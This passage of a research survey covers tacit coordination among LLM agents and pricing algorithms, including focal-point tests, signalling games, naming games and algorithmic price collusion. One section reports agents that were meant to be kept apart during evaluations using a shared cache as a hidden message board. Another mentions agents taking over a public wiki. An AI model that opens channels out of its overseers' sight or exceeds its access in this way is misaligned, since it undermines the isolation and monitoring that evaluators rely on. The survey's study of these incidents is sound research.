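Agents may also have to coordinate on the first attempt. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people often manage this by choosing a focal point, an option that stands out for reasons other than its payoff. For example, two people who win a prize if they name the same number between 1 and 100 tend to say 1, 50 or 100.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested focal points in more than 20 models. It used 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham, each of which had about 50 participants. Participants had to pick any answer, guess what a random partner would pick, or try to match the partner's answer.

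If *n* players choose among *m* options and *m*ⱼ of them choose option *j*, the probability that two random players agree is Σ *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1)/(*n*(*n* − 1)). Multiplying this by *m* gives a score that is comparable across questions with different numbers of options. Random choice scores about 1. If seven of ten players choose one of four options and the other three all choose another, the probability is 48/90 and the score is 2.1.

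A mixed set of seven models agreed with each other more than people did when the task was only to pick an answer. Their advantage shrank when the task was to guess or coordinate, and on the Nottingham questions people coordinated clearly better. The models tended to choose options that were central in some way, while people also drew on culture and personal meaning. When prompted to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans, the models matched or exceeded the human level.

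More reasoning did not help. When OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B reasoned for longer, it often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option on the list. The experimenters had shuffled the lists, so choosing the first option could not reliably lead two agents to the same answer.

Focal points fail when players disagree about what stands out. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, studied this in a game called Cat & Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and has to let Bob know which. She can switch a light on or leave it off at no cost, or remove a wall at a cost of 5 so that Bob sees the animal. Both earn 10 if Bob guesses correctly and lose 10 if he guesses wrong. Alice can end the game at once for a payoff of 1, and Bob can decline to guess for 0.5.

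The conventions "on means cat" and "on means dog" work equally well if both players use the same one. Let *p* be the probability that they do. If Bob guesses, a signal is worth 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10, while removing the wall is worth 10 − 5 = 5. Alice should therefore signal only if *p* is above ¾. With an unknown partner, she has no reason to think *p* is above ½, so she should remove the wall.

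Many of the models signalled anyway and presented their arbitrary choice as the natural one. In one game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other", then argued that switching the light on usually goes with the first option, the cat. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called "light on = dog" the natural convention and guessed wrong.

Hayler and colleagues also gave models the same situation 100 times. Several, including Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking, turned the light on no matter which animal they saw, so their signal contained no information. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the best strategy and nearly always removed the wall. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often with more reasoning effort, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

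The wording of the game also changed the models' behaviour, although the payoffs stayed the same. GPT models removed the wall more often when the light was red or blue instead of on or off. Models that wrote a program to play the game often relied on alphabetical order, pairing "cat" with "off" or "on" depending on whether they treated the light as a word or as a 0 and a 1. In German the order of the animals reverses, because *Hund* comes before *Katze*. Shared labels did help in a related game, where nearly all the programs matched A with 1 and C with 2.

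A simple instruction not to rely on arbitrary conventions made the models consistently remove the wall. The same instruction made agents too cautious in games where they had time to build a convention through play. Hayler and colleagues note that their results can't show whether the agents failed because they reasoned poorly about their partners or because they didn't notice that no convention existed yet.

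Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, tested reasoning about a partner's ignorance more directly. Two copies of a model receive different professions, say tailor and surgeon, and must choose the same word from a list such as "bicycle, scalpel, fabric, stitches". What they know about each other varies:

- If each knows the other's profession, the expected choice is "stitches", which suits both.
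- If the tailor knows about the surgeon but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor, the expected choice is "scalpel". The surgeon has only its own profession to go by, and the tailor should realise this.
- If neither knows the other's profession, the expected choice is "bicycle", which has nothing to do with either.

The prompts also tell both players who knows what. The experiment covered 14 models and 1,260 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly perfect in the first two conditions. In the second condition, most models agreed on the expected word in only 20 to 30% of games, compared with 6% for two players choosing at random. They usually failed because the better-informed player didn't account for what its partner didn't know. When neither player knew the other's profession, most models succeeded in 10 to 30% of games if the prompt asked them to think about the other player, and almost never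 otherwise. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled without that request.

The last condition may be a little unfair to the models. A tailor who reads "scalpel" and "stitches" could reasonably suspect its partner is a surgeon and choose "stitches". Rocca and colleagues would count a match on that word as accidental.

### When agents see what the others chose

In a naming game, pairs of agents repeatedly try to choose the same name, and researchers observe whether the whole population ends up using one. According to *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026), Ashery and co-authors showed in 2025 that language-model agents can develop shared conventions this way when any agent may meet any other. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert restricted who could meet by placing 16 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash on networks in which each had three neighbours. In every round, two neighbours each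 picked one of ten letters. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't.

Unlike Riedl's guessers, these agents could see their partners' choices. Each prompt listed the agent's last 2, 5 or 10 interactions, including the letter its partner had chosen. The agents formed conventions, but often several at once. In loosely clustered networks with a memory of two interactions, pairs matched 99.6% of the time at the end, and the population usually came close to using a single letter. With a memory of ten, they matched 85% of the time and more letters survived. In tightly clustered networks, neighbours matched about 90% of the time while different parts of the network kept different letters. An agent deep inside one cluster could wrongly believe that everyone used its letter, much like a sender in Cochran and Barrett's experiment who never saw the other senders' signals.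 However, no one knows what the agents believed, because the prompt asked only for a letter.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also tested which of two learning rules better described the agents' choices. Under fictitious play, an agent values each letter by how often its partners have chosen it, much as Boutilier's agents do. A letter that partners chose with frequency *b* is worth 100*b* − 50(1 − *b*). Under reward learning, an agent values each letter by its average payoff. The rules differ most after a failure. If an agent chose M and its partner chose Y, fictitious play raises the value of Y, while reward learning only lowers the value of M. Fictitious play fitted the agents' choices better at every memory length.

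This is evidence that the agents used information about their partners, but their prompt included that information and a question about which letter was most likely to succeed. An agent with payoff-only feedback couldn't have used this form of fictitious play, because it would have learned from a failure only that its partner chose one of the nine other letters.

Researchers disagree about whether such regularities are norms. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes that a regularity is a norm only if the agents' reactions to one another sustain it and similar groups could settle on a different one. The paper excludes agents that each learn the best response to a fixed environment, because no agent then knows or is affected by whether another conforms. Payoff-only learners in the majority game fall between these cases. They may be unaware of one another, but each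 one's payoff depends on what the others do, and a second group might settle on the other letter.

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, considers agents that see everyone's actions but don't know how those actions determine payoffs. Each agent privately receives its own payoff, with some random noise. It starts with a finite list of possible payoff tables and a finite list of strategies the others might follow. If *m*(*a*) is the average payoff that table *m* gives for the combination of actions *a*, the agent updates its probability for each table by Bayes' rule:

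π(*m* | history) ∝ π₀(*m*) × ∏ ψ(*r*ₛ; *m*(*a*ₛ)).

Here π₀(*m*) is the table's initial probability, and ψ is the likelihood of the payoff *r*ₛ that the agent received in round *s*. The agent then draws one table and one strategy at random, according to their current probabilities, and does what would be best if both were correct.

Drawing a payoff table at random makes an agent experiment. Suppose Cara can see that Ann and Ben are hunting. She gives a 20% probability to a table in which joining them has a payoff of 3, and 80% to one in which the payoff is 0. Her expected payoff from Stag is then 0.6, so she would always choose Hare if she cared only about the current round. If she draws a table at random according to these probabilities, she will act on the first table about once every five rounds and soon learn that it is correct.

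Kang proves that such agents eventually behave almost as they would in some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. They need to learn only the payoffs that could affect their decisions, so they can stay wrong about the others. For example, Cara doesn't need to know her payoff from hunting alone if Ann and Ben keep hunting under every strategy she considers possible.

The theorem requires a grain of truth in each agent's lists. It assumes that experience eventually rules out every mistake that matters to an agent's decisions, which excludes the traps in which costly mistakes persist. Agents must also see the actions everyone took, *a*ₛ, because the formula uses them. An agent that sees only its own payoff could not tell whether its payoff table was wrong or the round had gone badly. Kang reports that simulations with two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B in five games agreed with the theory. A separate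 procedure built around the model drew the strategies and compared their results, so the simulations don't show that the model would reason this way unaided.

### Agents that open a channel of their own

Agents may find ways to share their actions even when experimenters hide them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart during evaluations discovered that they could all read directory names in a shared cache. About 1,200 of them used it as a message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) recounts this incident and examines when agents communicate without being told to.

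Five agents, all copies of the same model, each had to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions. Each agent could test a limited number of inputs per function, and its score depended only on its own predictions. The prompt mentioned a shared message board, but it did not mention the other agents or whether anyone else had the same functions.

When the agents had identical tasks and eight tests per function, copies of GPT-6 Astra posted about 35 messages per run and copies of GPT-6.1 Sol about 28. GPT-6 Luna and three Claude models posted none. Google's Gemini 4 Argon gained most from the board, with its average score rising from 0.63 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect. In one run, its agents asked one another to hold back their tests until they had a joint plan. They then divided the remaining tests among themselves, which amounts to a short-lived arrangement for a complementary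 game.

The agents talked more when they had something to gain from it. With 16 tests per function, Sol agents whose functions were all the same posted about 32 messages per run after first reading a colleague's post, compared with about 8 when none were the same. In one run without shared functions, an agent replied to a proposal to pool data by reporting that its values didn't match, and posted nothing more. By comparing results, it had found out that the functions differed, which it could not have learned from its own score.

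In another version, Eichhorn and colleagues removed the board and left a note from a fictitious "Agent 006" in a shared folder, asking other agents to share data. Sol and Astra agents replied in every run with four or eight tests per function. Some agents of other models ignored the note as irrelevant or untrustworthy. When the folder was empty, no agent wrote anything. Agents that replied to Agent 006 may have falsely believed that it existed, but their replies could still work because real agents read the same folder.

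### What the studies measured

Taken together, the answers to the three questions are as follows:

| Study | Were the others' actions hidden? | Did a shared convention form? | Were beliefs measured against the truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riedl | Yes | No lasting one, as each game ended with the first success | No |
| Aharon and colleagues | Yes, with no feedback at all | Often agreement on single choices | No |
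| Hayler and colleagues, Cat & Dog | In part, as Bob sees the signal | Rarely between different models | No |
| Rocca and colleagues | Yes, with no feedback at all | Agreement on single choices, reliable only in the strongest model | In part: claims about what the partner knew |
| Mehdizadeh and Hilbert | No | Yes, often several in one population | No |
| Kang | No, only payoffs were private | In theory, play approaches an equilibrium | In theory, forecasts of play become accurate |
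| Eichhorn and colleagues | Yes, unless agents shared them | Temporary divisions of work in some groups | No |

None of these studies combines hidden actions, a lasting convention and a test of what the agents believe. The naming game produced the clearest conventions, but its agents saw their partners' choices. In Riedl's game the choices were hidden, but groups had no convention to establish for future play.

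Aharon and colleagues asked models to guess what a partner would pick, which came close to measuring beliefs. But their index measures only how far the guesses agreed with one another, and a group can agree on a wrong guess. Rocca and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro check whether each agent's reasoning fitted the facts in its prompt. This does compare the reasoning with the truth, but about what the partner knew, not what the partner would do. They have not yet tested how well these automated judgements agree with human judgements.

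### Do an agent's stated reasons reveal its beliefs?

There is some evidence that an agent's written reasoning records the beliefs behind its choice. In the study by Rocca and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B wrote reasoning that fitted the prompt, and their choices followed from it. Models also tended to have fewer accidental matches when prompted to give reasoning, so writing out reasons seems to affect what an agent does.

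But an agent's stated reasons often fail to match or explain its choice. Rocca and colleagues found many games in which an agent described both players' knowledge correctly and the pair still failed to coordinate. In Cat & Dog, Gemini 3 Pro recognised that neither convention was better and then acted as though one was. An agent in Eichhorn and colleagues' study planned to share its data but finished without doing so. One of Riedl's agents justified its guess with "In my experience (whether it's corraling cattle or wrangling numbers)", but that experience came from its persona, and its prompt already included an instruction to guess the midpoint.

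However, a mismatch between a statement and a choice doesn't prove that the statement was insincere or wrong. Kang cites work by Yamin and colleagues, who found that the probabilities models state in decision tasks don't fit the choices they make. Kang interprets this as models sampling from their beliefs instead of always acting on the most likely one. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 70% chance that its partner will pick L. If it samples, it will act as though the partner will pick R in about three rounds out of ten, even though it reported its belief accurately. A single choice is then weak evidence of what the agent believes, so testing its stated belief requires looking at its choices over many rounds.

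Changing the prompt can also show what drives a choice. The GPT models' behaviour changed when the light became red or blue, although the colour had no effect on the payoffs. An explanation based only on payoffs and the partner's likely reasoning must therefore be incomplete. Likewise, when an agent in the majority game writes "the others are both picking L", it may be summarising a belief that guides its choice, or producing a plausible explanation for repeating a letter that was rewarded.

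### What copies of one model can expect of each other

Lewis assumed that agents reason alike. Copies of one model fit this assumption better than any two people do, because they share all their training. If they know they are copies, each could in principle predict the other accurately, without observing it, by working out what it would do in the other's place.

Copies that share a tendency can coordinate better if they also know about it. Suppose that in Cat & Dog each copy uses "on means cat" 80% of the time and the opposite convention otherwise. If they choose independently, they match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Signalling then earns 3.6 on average, less than the 5 from removing the wall. If both know about the tendency and always follow the more common convention, they match every time and earn 10. If each copy uses each convention half the time, knowing this doesn't help.

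There is good evidence that models share tendencies. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on means cat" and so coordinated well with itself. Aharon and colleagues found that models from the same family agreed substantially more than mixed groups did. The models they tested also did best relative to people when the task was only to pick an answer, which gives a player no reason to think about anyone else. One would expect this if the models agreed because they were alike, and people agreed partly by thinking about each other.

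Some tendencies are too weak to help copies of a model coordinate. When Mehdizadeh and Hilbert asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for a letter 2,000 times without any history, it chose each of the ten letters about equally often. Two copies would therefore match on their first attempt about one time in ten, however accurately they predicted each other. Shared experience produced more agreement than shared training in this game. Given the same histories, models from Anthropic and OpenAI chose the same letter as Gemini about 95% of the time.

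The evidence that copies have accurate expectations of each other is much weaker. Hayler and colleagues told agents that their partner was an identical copy, which should have helped any model with a stable idea of the natural convention, but coordination got worse. GPT-5.2, as Alice, removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise switched the light on for both animals. A partner who relied on that signal would be right only half the time. The agents acted as if they and their copies shared a natural convention, but their own behaviour showed none.

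Gemini 3.1 Pro's results in the study by Rocca and colleagues are the best evidence on the other side. The tailor and the surgeon had different information and still chose the same word, so a shared preference for particular words can't easily explain their success. But every model played only with itself, so we can't tell how much of this success came from reasoning about a partner's knowledge and how much from having a partner that reasons the same way.

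Agents that agree because of their training may also not have formed the convention themselves. If new pairs of Gemini 3 Pro always arrive at "on means cat", they fail Anagnou and Salge's test that similar groups could have settled on something else. Their agreement is still a convention by the provisional definition, since "on means dog" would have worked just as well. But the agents got it from training instead of working it out together, and their expectation is accurate only while their partners have the same training. If a different model replaced its partner, an agent that sees only its own payoffs might find out only if those payoffs changed.

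## Pricing algorithms and AI agents in commercial use

Companies already use software that learns from little more than its own results. A shop's pricing program may record only the prices it charged and the amounts it sold, even though its sales also depend on what rival shops charge. *Algorithmic Collusion* (Hansen, Misra and Pai, 2021) cites a 2016 estimate that only 2.4% of sellers of popular products on Amazon used algorithms that took competitors' prices into account. The others may have used simpler programs or set their prices by hand.

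### Demand curves that leave out the rival

Suppose Ann and Ben run competing shops. If Ann charges *p* and Ben charges *p′*, she sells 1 − *p* + ½*p′* units, and Ben's sales follow the same formula with the prices swapped. Neither has any costs, so profit equals price times sales, and Ann's best price is ½ + ¼*p′*. In the only Nash equilibrium, both charge ⅔. If they set prices together to maximize their combined profit, both would charge 1, the monopoly price. The simulations in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) use the same numbers.

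Neither shopkeeper realises that the other's price matters. Each fits a straight line to their own past prices and sales, then charges the price that would earn most if the line were correct. Suppose the two prices have always been equal, perhaps because both shops offer the same discounts at the same times of year. Ann's sales have then always been 1 − *p* + ½*p* = 1 − ½*p*, so the line 1 − ½*p* fits her records perfectly. It implies a profit of *p*(1 − ½*p*), which is highest at a price of 1. Ann and Ben therefore both charge 1.

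| Ann's price | Ben's price | Sales Ann's line predicts | Ann's actual sales | Ann's actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.47 |
| ⅔ | ⅔ | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

Ann's records contain cases like the first three rows but none like the last. If she alone cut her price to 0.75, she would earn 0.56, but her line predicts only 0.47. She is wrong about what determines her payoff, and she won't find out as long as Ben's price keeps moving with hers. Both shops earn more than they would in the Nash equilibrium, at their customers' expense.

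*Learning Cycles in Bertrand Competition with Differentiated Commodities and Competing Learning Rules* (Anufriev, Kopányi and Tuinstra, 2012) calls such outcomes self-sustaining equilibria, a term from Brousseau and Kirman. In such an equilibrium, the demand each firm expects at its current price equals its actual demand. This is the pricing version of a self-confirming equilibrium.

Many other prices can sustain themselves too. If both shops always charge 0.8, each sells 0.6, and Ann has only one data point to fit. The line 1.2 − 0.75*p* passes through it and makes 0.8 look like the best price. If both always charge 0.5 and sell 0.75, the line 1.5 − 1.5*p* does the same for 0.5. The economist Alan Kirman began studying such sellers in 1975. *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2015) shows that two such sellers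 can reach the Nash price, the monopoly price or many others, depending on where they start.

According to Baek and colleagues, that result shows which prices can last but not which ones are likely. In their model, sellers first try random prices independently, then stop experimenting and follow their fitted lines. Suppose Ann and Ben experiment around the same average price. If they vary their prices only slightly and then continue for long enough, they permanently charge that average if it is between ⅔ and 1. From any other starting average, both end up charging 1.

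Even sellers whose starting prices are too low can reach the monopoly price. If both start around 0.5, their independent experiments give each a roughly correct idea of how customers respond to price, so both raise their prices towards 0.625. But because they raise them together, each sells about 0.69 units instead of the 0.625 it expected. Each time a seller refits its demand line, customers look less sensitive to price, so it raises its price again.

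Chance also affects where prices settle. In simulations that started around 0.66, just below the Nash price, about a quarter of runs stayed near that price and the rest moved close to 1. Larger experiments at the start kept prices nearer the Nash level. When sales are noisy, no line fits perfectly, and each seller uses the closest one, much as in a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

Sellers who keep experimenting can correct the error if their experiments are independent. Light and Wang (2026), in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, study sellers who constantly try prices slightly above and below their current one. Prices approach the Nash equilibrium when the experiments are independent, even if no seller sees a rival's price, but when the experiments are correlated, each seller acts as though its rivals' prices will move with its own. If Ann and Ben run experiments of equal size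 with correlation ρ, they end up charging 2/(3 − ρ), which rises from ⅔ at ρ = 0 to 0.8 at ρ = ½ and 1 at ρ = 1.

Sellers can run correlated price experiments without planning to. Light and Wang point out that Amazon limits how often software can request data and change prices, which encourages sellers to update in batches at regular times. Many sellers also use the same pricing services, and events such as Black Friday move many prices at once. Correlation can raise prices, but it can also push them below the Nash level if small sellers watch one large seller and not each other.

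### When two algorithms run the same experiment

Hansen and colleagues show that pricing algorithms' experiments can become correlated without any outside cause. They simulated two sellers that each chose among 91 prices from $0.10 to $1.00 and saw only their own profits. Each seller's demand was 0.48 − 0.9*p* + 0.6*p′*, where *p* is its own price and *p′* is its rival's, which gives a Nash price of $0.40 and a monopoly price of $0.80.

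Both sellers used a bandit algorithm, which treats each price like a slot machine with an unknown average payout. In its basic form, the algorithm gives each price an index equal to its average profit so far plus √(2 ln *t*/*n*), where *t* is the round number and *n* is how many times the seller has charged that price. It then charges the price with the highest index. The second term is large for prices that the seller has rarely tried, so the algorithm keeps returning to them.

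The outcome depended on the amount of random noise in profits. After two million rounds, the median price was $0.47 at the highest noise level and $0.75 at the lowest. The two sellers' prices were within a cent of each other in 3% of simulations with the most noise and 69% of those with the least.

Hansen and colleagues explain this with a proof for two prices and no noise. With prices of $0.40 and $0.80, each seller earns 0.192 if both charge the high price and 0.144 if both charge the low one. If their prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 0.24 and the other earns nothing. In the first two rounds, each algorithm tries each price once. If they try the prices in the same order, both record 0.192 for the high price and 0.144 for the low one. If they try them in opposite orders, both record 0 for the high price and 0.24 for the low one.

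Either way, the two algorithms have identical records after round two, so they make identical choices from then on. They collect data only on rounds in which both charge the same price, and the high price earns more in those rounds. The proportion of rounds at the low price shrinks towards zero.

Noise breaks this pattern by giving the sellers different records. They then try the low price at different times, and each finds that it earns more as the cheaper seller.

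In a supplement, Hansen, Misra and Pai (2020) calculate that if two sellers' prices always matched, each seller would estimate from a fitted line that raising its price by $1 reduces its sales by 0.3 units. The true reduction is 0.9 units when only one seller raises its price. The main paper describes this error as overestimating price sensitivity, but the sellers would be underestimating it.

Whether the algorithms' records are false depends on what we take them to describe. An average of about 0.144 for the low price is a good forecast of what the algorithm will earn when it next charges that price, because the other algorithm will switch in the same round, but it is a poor forecast for an owner who overrides the algorithm and cuts the price while the rival's stays the same. Ann's line is more clearly mistaken, because it predicts sales only from her own price. But neither Ann nor the algorithm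 predicts what the rival will do.

The high prices also depend on the choice of algorithm. When Hansen and colleagues used a rule that picks a random price in 1% of rounds and otherwise picks the price with the best average payoff, prices stayed close to $0.41 at every noise level. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* reports that most common bandit algorithms reach the Nash equilibrium, and that high prices appear only when all sellers run the same version of certain algorithms. Competitors might often run the same version if they buy their software from the same company.

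### Why the high price is not a convention

Ann and Ben's game has only one Nash equilibrium, so it is not a coordination game, even though their shared price of 1 looks like a convention. The two-price version is a prisoner's dilemma, with the low price as defection. The high price lasts only because the sellers are wrong about demand. If Ann learned the true demand formula, she would cut her price to 0.75. If Ben learned it too, his best reply would be about 0.69, and further replies would bring both prices down to ⅔. In the majority game, by contrast, Ann would keep picking L even if she learned that she was wrong about Cara.

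Pricing becomes more like a coordination game when sellers can see and respond to each other's prices. If Ann expects Ben to match any cut at once, she may gain nothing by undercutting him. Many different prices can then be stable, and the sellers have to settle on one. Ann's expectation may be correct, so a high price doesn't have to depend on a mistake.

### Petrol stations and online sellers

The best field evidence comes from sellers that could see each other's prices. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations had bought it, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. The signs included more frequent price changes and faster responses to competitors, according to a summary of the research by Clark and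 Ershov (2023) in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The researchers classed stations as adopters if they showed at least two of the four signs within four weeks, and about 20% did.

Stations that adopt new software may differ from the rest in other ways, such as having better managers. The researchers therefore based their estimates on how widely each station's brand had adopted the software, since a brand's decision should depend less on conditions at any one station. They estimated that adoption raised margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, by about 15%. Stations with no local competitor saw no increase. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, and the increase was then almost 40%.

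These stations could see much more than their own payoffs. German stations have had to report price changes in real time since 2013, and websites and apps publish the changes. Software makers also advertise that their products can use competitors' prices.

In an earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) report that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a two-station market had adopted pricing algorithms. The stations also became more likely to respond immediately to a competitor's price cut with their own, but no more likely to follow an increase. This suggests that the algorithms correctly learned that undercutting these competitors was unprofitable.

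The evidence does not rule out other explanations. The researchers had the stations' prices but not the software's internal estimates, and they could not tell whether competing stations used the same program. A station's software could have received competitors' prices and still estimated demand wrongly.

Hansen and colleagues looked for signs of their mechanism in Amazon prices from 2014 and 2015. For each of 830 products, they compared the prices of the two most prominent sellers, recorded every 25 minutes. The correlations clustered near 0 and near 1, as in the simulations. Products with the steadiest demand, judged by how regularly new reviews appeared, tended to have more closely correlated prices and higher prices relative to other sellers.

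The median price correlation was 0.54 for pairs in which neither seller had already been identified as using an algorithm that tracks competitors, and 0.14 for pairs in which both had. This fits the idea that correlated prices can arise without anyone watching a rival, but shared costs or software could also explain it. Hansen and colleagues did not know the sellers' algorithms or costs, and they don't claim that their mechanism caused the pattern.

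Repricing tools on Amazon are a simpler example of deployed programs acting alike. Light and Wang cite Musolff (2025), who found that these tools often reset prices at night, when sales are low. Sellers whose tools do this can move their prices together without communicating, which could create the correlated data that mislead a seller like Ann.

In the United States, plaintiffs filed more than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 against RealPage, which makes software for setting rents, alleging that the software let landlords coordinate. Clark and Ershov compare the alleged arrangement to one in which competitors coordinate through a shared intermediary. A program that pools data from several landlords uses far more information than one landlord's own results, so this arrangement would also differ from payoff-only learning. Baek and colleagues, however, used estimates from Greater Boston to simulate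 landlords who ignore each other's rents. The simulated rents often ended above the Nash level, but this shows only that the mechanism could work in such a market.

Language models can also set prices, and Baek and colleagues cite recent studies of whether these models collude. Unlike a bandit algorithm, a language model can produce a written prediction of what its competitors will do.

### Agents that share a service

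AI agents acting for different people increasingly share resources, such as computing budgets and queues for merging code. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) simulated this with 77 scenarios and five language models. In some trials, a single coordinating agent served every user. In others, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message each other in only some of these trials.

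Separate agents did especially badly when researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result as a coordinator, 30% as a team of agents that could message each other, and 7% as a team that could not. The corresponding figures for Claude Sonnet 5 were 32%, 12% and 2%.

Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. Among teams that could exchange messages, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. Adding a lead agent to direct the others improved results at every team size. Paliskara and colleagues think this fits with nobody taking responsibility for setting priorities. Each agent might have expected another to step in, but they might also have been inactive for other reasons.

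Agents sometimes did better when they could not send messages. In a simulated clinic, agents had to find urgent appointments for patients when the calendar was full. Opus 5 teams succeeded 81% of the time without messages and 69.5% with them. The teams without messages could still see the calendar and shared notes about patients, so they had much more information than learners that see only their own payoffs.

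In another set of scenarios, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a special request. Somebody had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the final order or booking, but it often had not arrived when that agent acted. The order or booking met the request in 56 to 68% of cases when the agent had received it, and in 19 to 36% when it had not. An agent that has not received the request may have an outdated view of what others want, which is different from misunderstanding a convention the group already follows.

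*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) simulates a situation closer to that of the inactive players who never learn that conditions have changed. Agents choose between two services, A and B, without seeing one another's choices. They receive an early report that A has no capacity, and all of them use B for two rounds. Agents that keep avoiding A because of the old report can't learn from their own results whether it has recovered, so the experimenters' program sends one agent to A, where its job succeeds.

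Sharing this success with the nine remaining agents brought A back into use, but sometimes all nine chose A and left B idle. The reported figures imply that A could complete six jobs and B two, so the nine agents could complete eight jobs if they filled both, but only six if they all went to A. Correcting the false belief about A helped each agent see a better option but did not help them split up between A and B. If each had instead chosen A independently with probability 0.81, they would have completed 7.29 jobs on average.

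### What the records leave out

Paliskara and colleagues also cite two real incidents reported in 2026 as examples of harm caused by multiple agents. One involved the AI platform Hugging Face, and in the other a group of agents took over a public wiki. We would need to know what the agents could see of each other's actions, and what they expected, to count either incident as a case of mistaken coordination.

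The other studies lack this information too. In the pricing simulations, researchers know each seller's false model because they wrote it. The field studies had prices but no record of what the software predicted. Paliskara and colleagues measured what agents did and how well they served their users, but not what the agents expected of one another. Their closest measure came from a language model that looked for unsupported claims about people and found them in 58% of Opus 5 team episodes in the group-booking scenarios. They had not checked its judgements against human readers', and a false claim about a user's wishes is different from a false belief about another agent's actions.

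Useful records for pricing software would include every input the program had when it set a price, the sales it predicted at that price and at others, and competitors' prices at the time. These would help distinguish Ann's situation from one like that of the German petrol stations. A program that never receives Ben's price and predicts sales of 0.625 at a price of 0.75 is wrong about what would happen if Ann alone cut her price. But if the program receives Ben's price and its prediction assumes he will match the cut, the same sales figure may be right.

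For language-model agents, the records would need to show which messages and results each agent had received before it acted, what it predicted the others would do, and what they then did. The prediction has to be recorded before the outcome, since an agent can easily produce a plausible explanation afterwards. The records would also need to cover many rounds with the same group, because a single failed booking can't show whether a convention has formed.

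## When a false belief does damage and how to detect it

Many false beliefs about a convention do no harm as long as everyone keeps to it. We can check whether one does harm by holding the other players' actions fixed and comparing what the player earns with the most it could earn. By this measure, Ann loses nothing in the majority game by falsely believing that Cara picks R half the time, but Cara loses 2 per round in the threshold hunt because of her false belief that nobody hunts.

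This comparison covers only the player who makes the error. The shopkeepers who overlook each other earn more because of their mistake, at their customers' expense.

Cara's error also keeps her from finding out that she is wrong. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, contrast this kind of error with that of a government that changes its policy because of a false belief about how people will respond. The consequences of the new policy are evidence that the belief was false.

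A harmless false belief can become harmful when the payoffs change, a player stops responding to the others, or a new player replaces a partner.

### When the payoffs change

Suppose the majority game changes so that players earn 1 only if all three match, and anyone may sit out for a guaranteed 0.8. If Ann knew that Ben and Cara always pick L, she would pick L too and earn 1. But she thinks she would now earn only ½ on average from L, so she sits out. Ben and Cara then earn nothing until they sit out too. Ann gets 0.8 whatever they do, so she never learns that she was wrong about Cara.

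Something similar may have happened between Britain and its American colonies, according to work by the historian Jack Rakove, the political scientist Barry Weingast and others. For decades before the 1760s, Britain largely left the colonies' domestic affairs alone, and the colonies stayed loyal. The colonists thought long custom had made self-government their right. The British thought that Parliament was supreme throughout the empire, and that colonial self-government was a privilege they allowed because it was convenient, especially while they needed a united front against France. Neither side knew how differently the other saw the arrangement, and no event revealed it.

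This was a coordination game with two equilibria. Both sides liked the existing arrangement best. But if Britain intervened, the colonists would rather revolt than submit, and if the colonists revolted, Britain would rather intervene than leave them alone.

France's defeat in the Seven Years' War removed the threat, and Britain wanted the colonies to help pay for the war. The Sugar Act of 1764 and the Stamp Act of 1765 imposed fairly small taxes, but the colonists considered them unlawful. The British took the protests as disloyalty and suspended New York's assembly. The conflict led to war in 1775.

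The change in payoffs might not have been enough to cause a war. Suppose that after its victory Britain most wanted to tax colonies that stayed loyal, but still preferred the old arrangement to a revolt. If it had known that the colonists would resist, it would have left them alone. The British had long been wrong about why the colonists cooperated, but the mistake did damage only when they used it to predict how the colonists would react to a tax. Dekel and colleagues assume that players use information about one another's payoffs to make such predictions, and Britain's information about the colonists' payoffs was wrong.

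The case is only suggestive. Each side could see what the other did, and they might have fought over taxes even if they had understood each other perfectly.

### When one player stops responding

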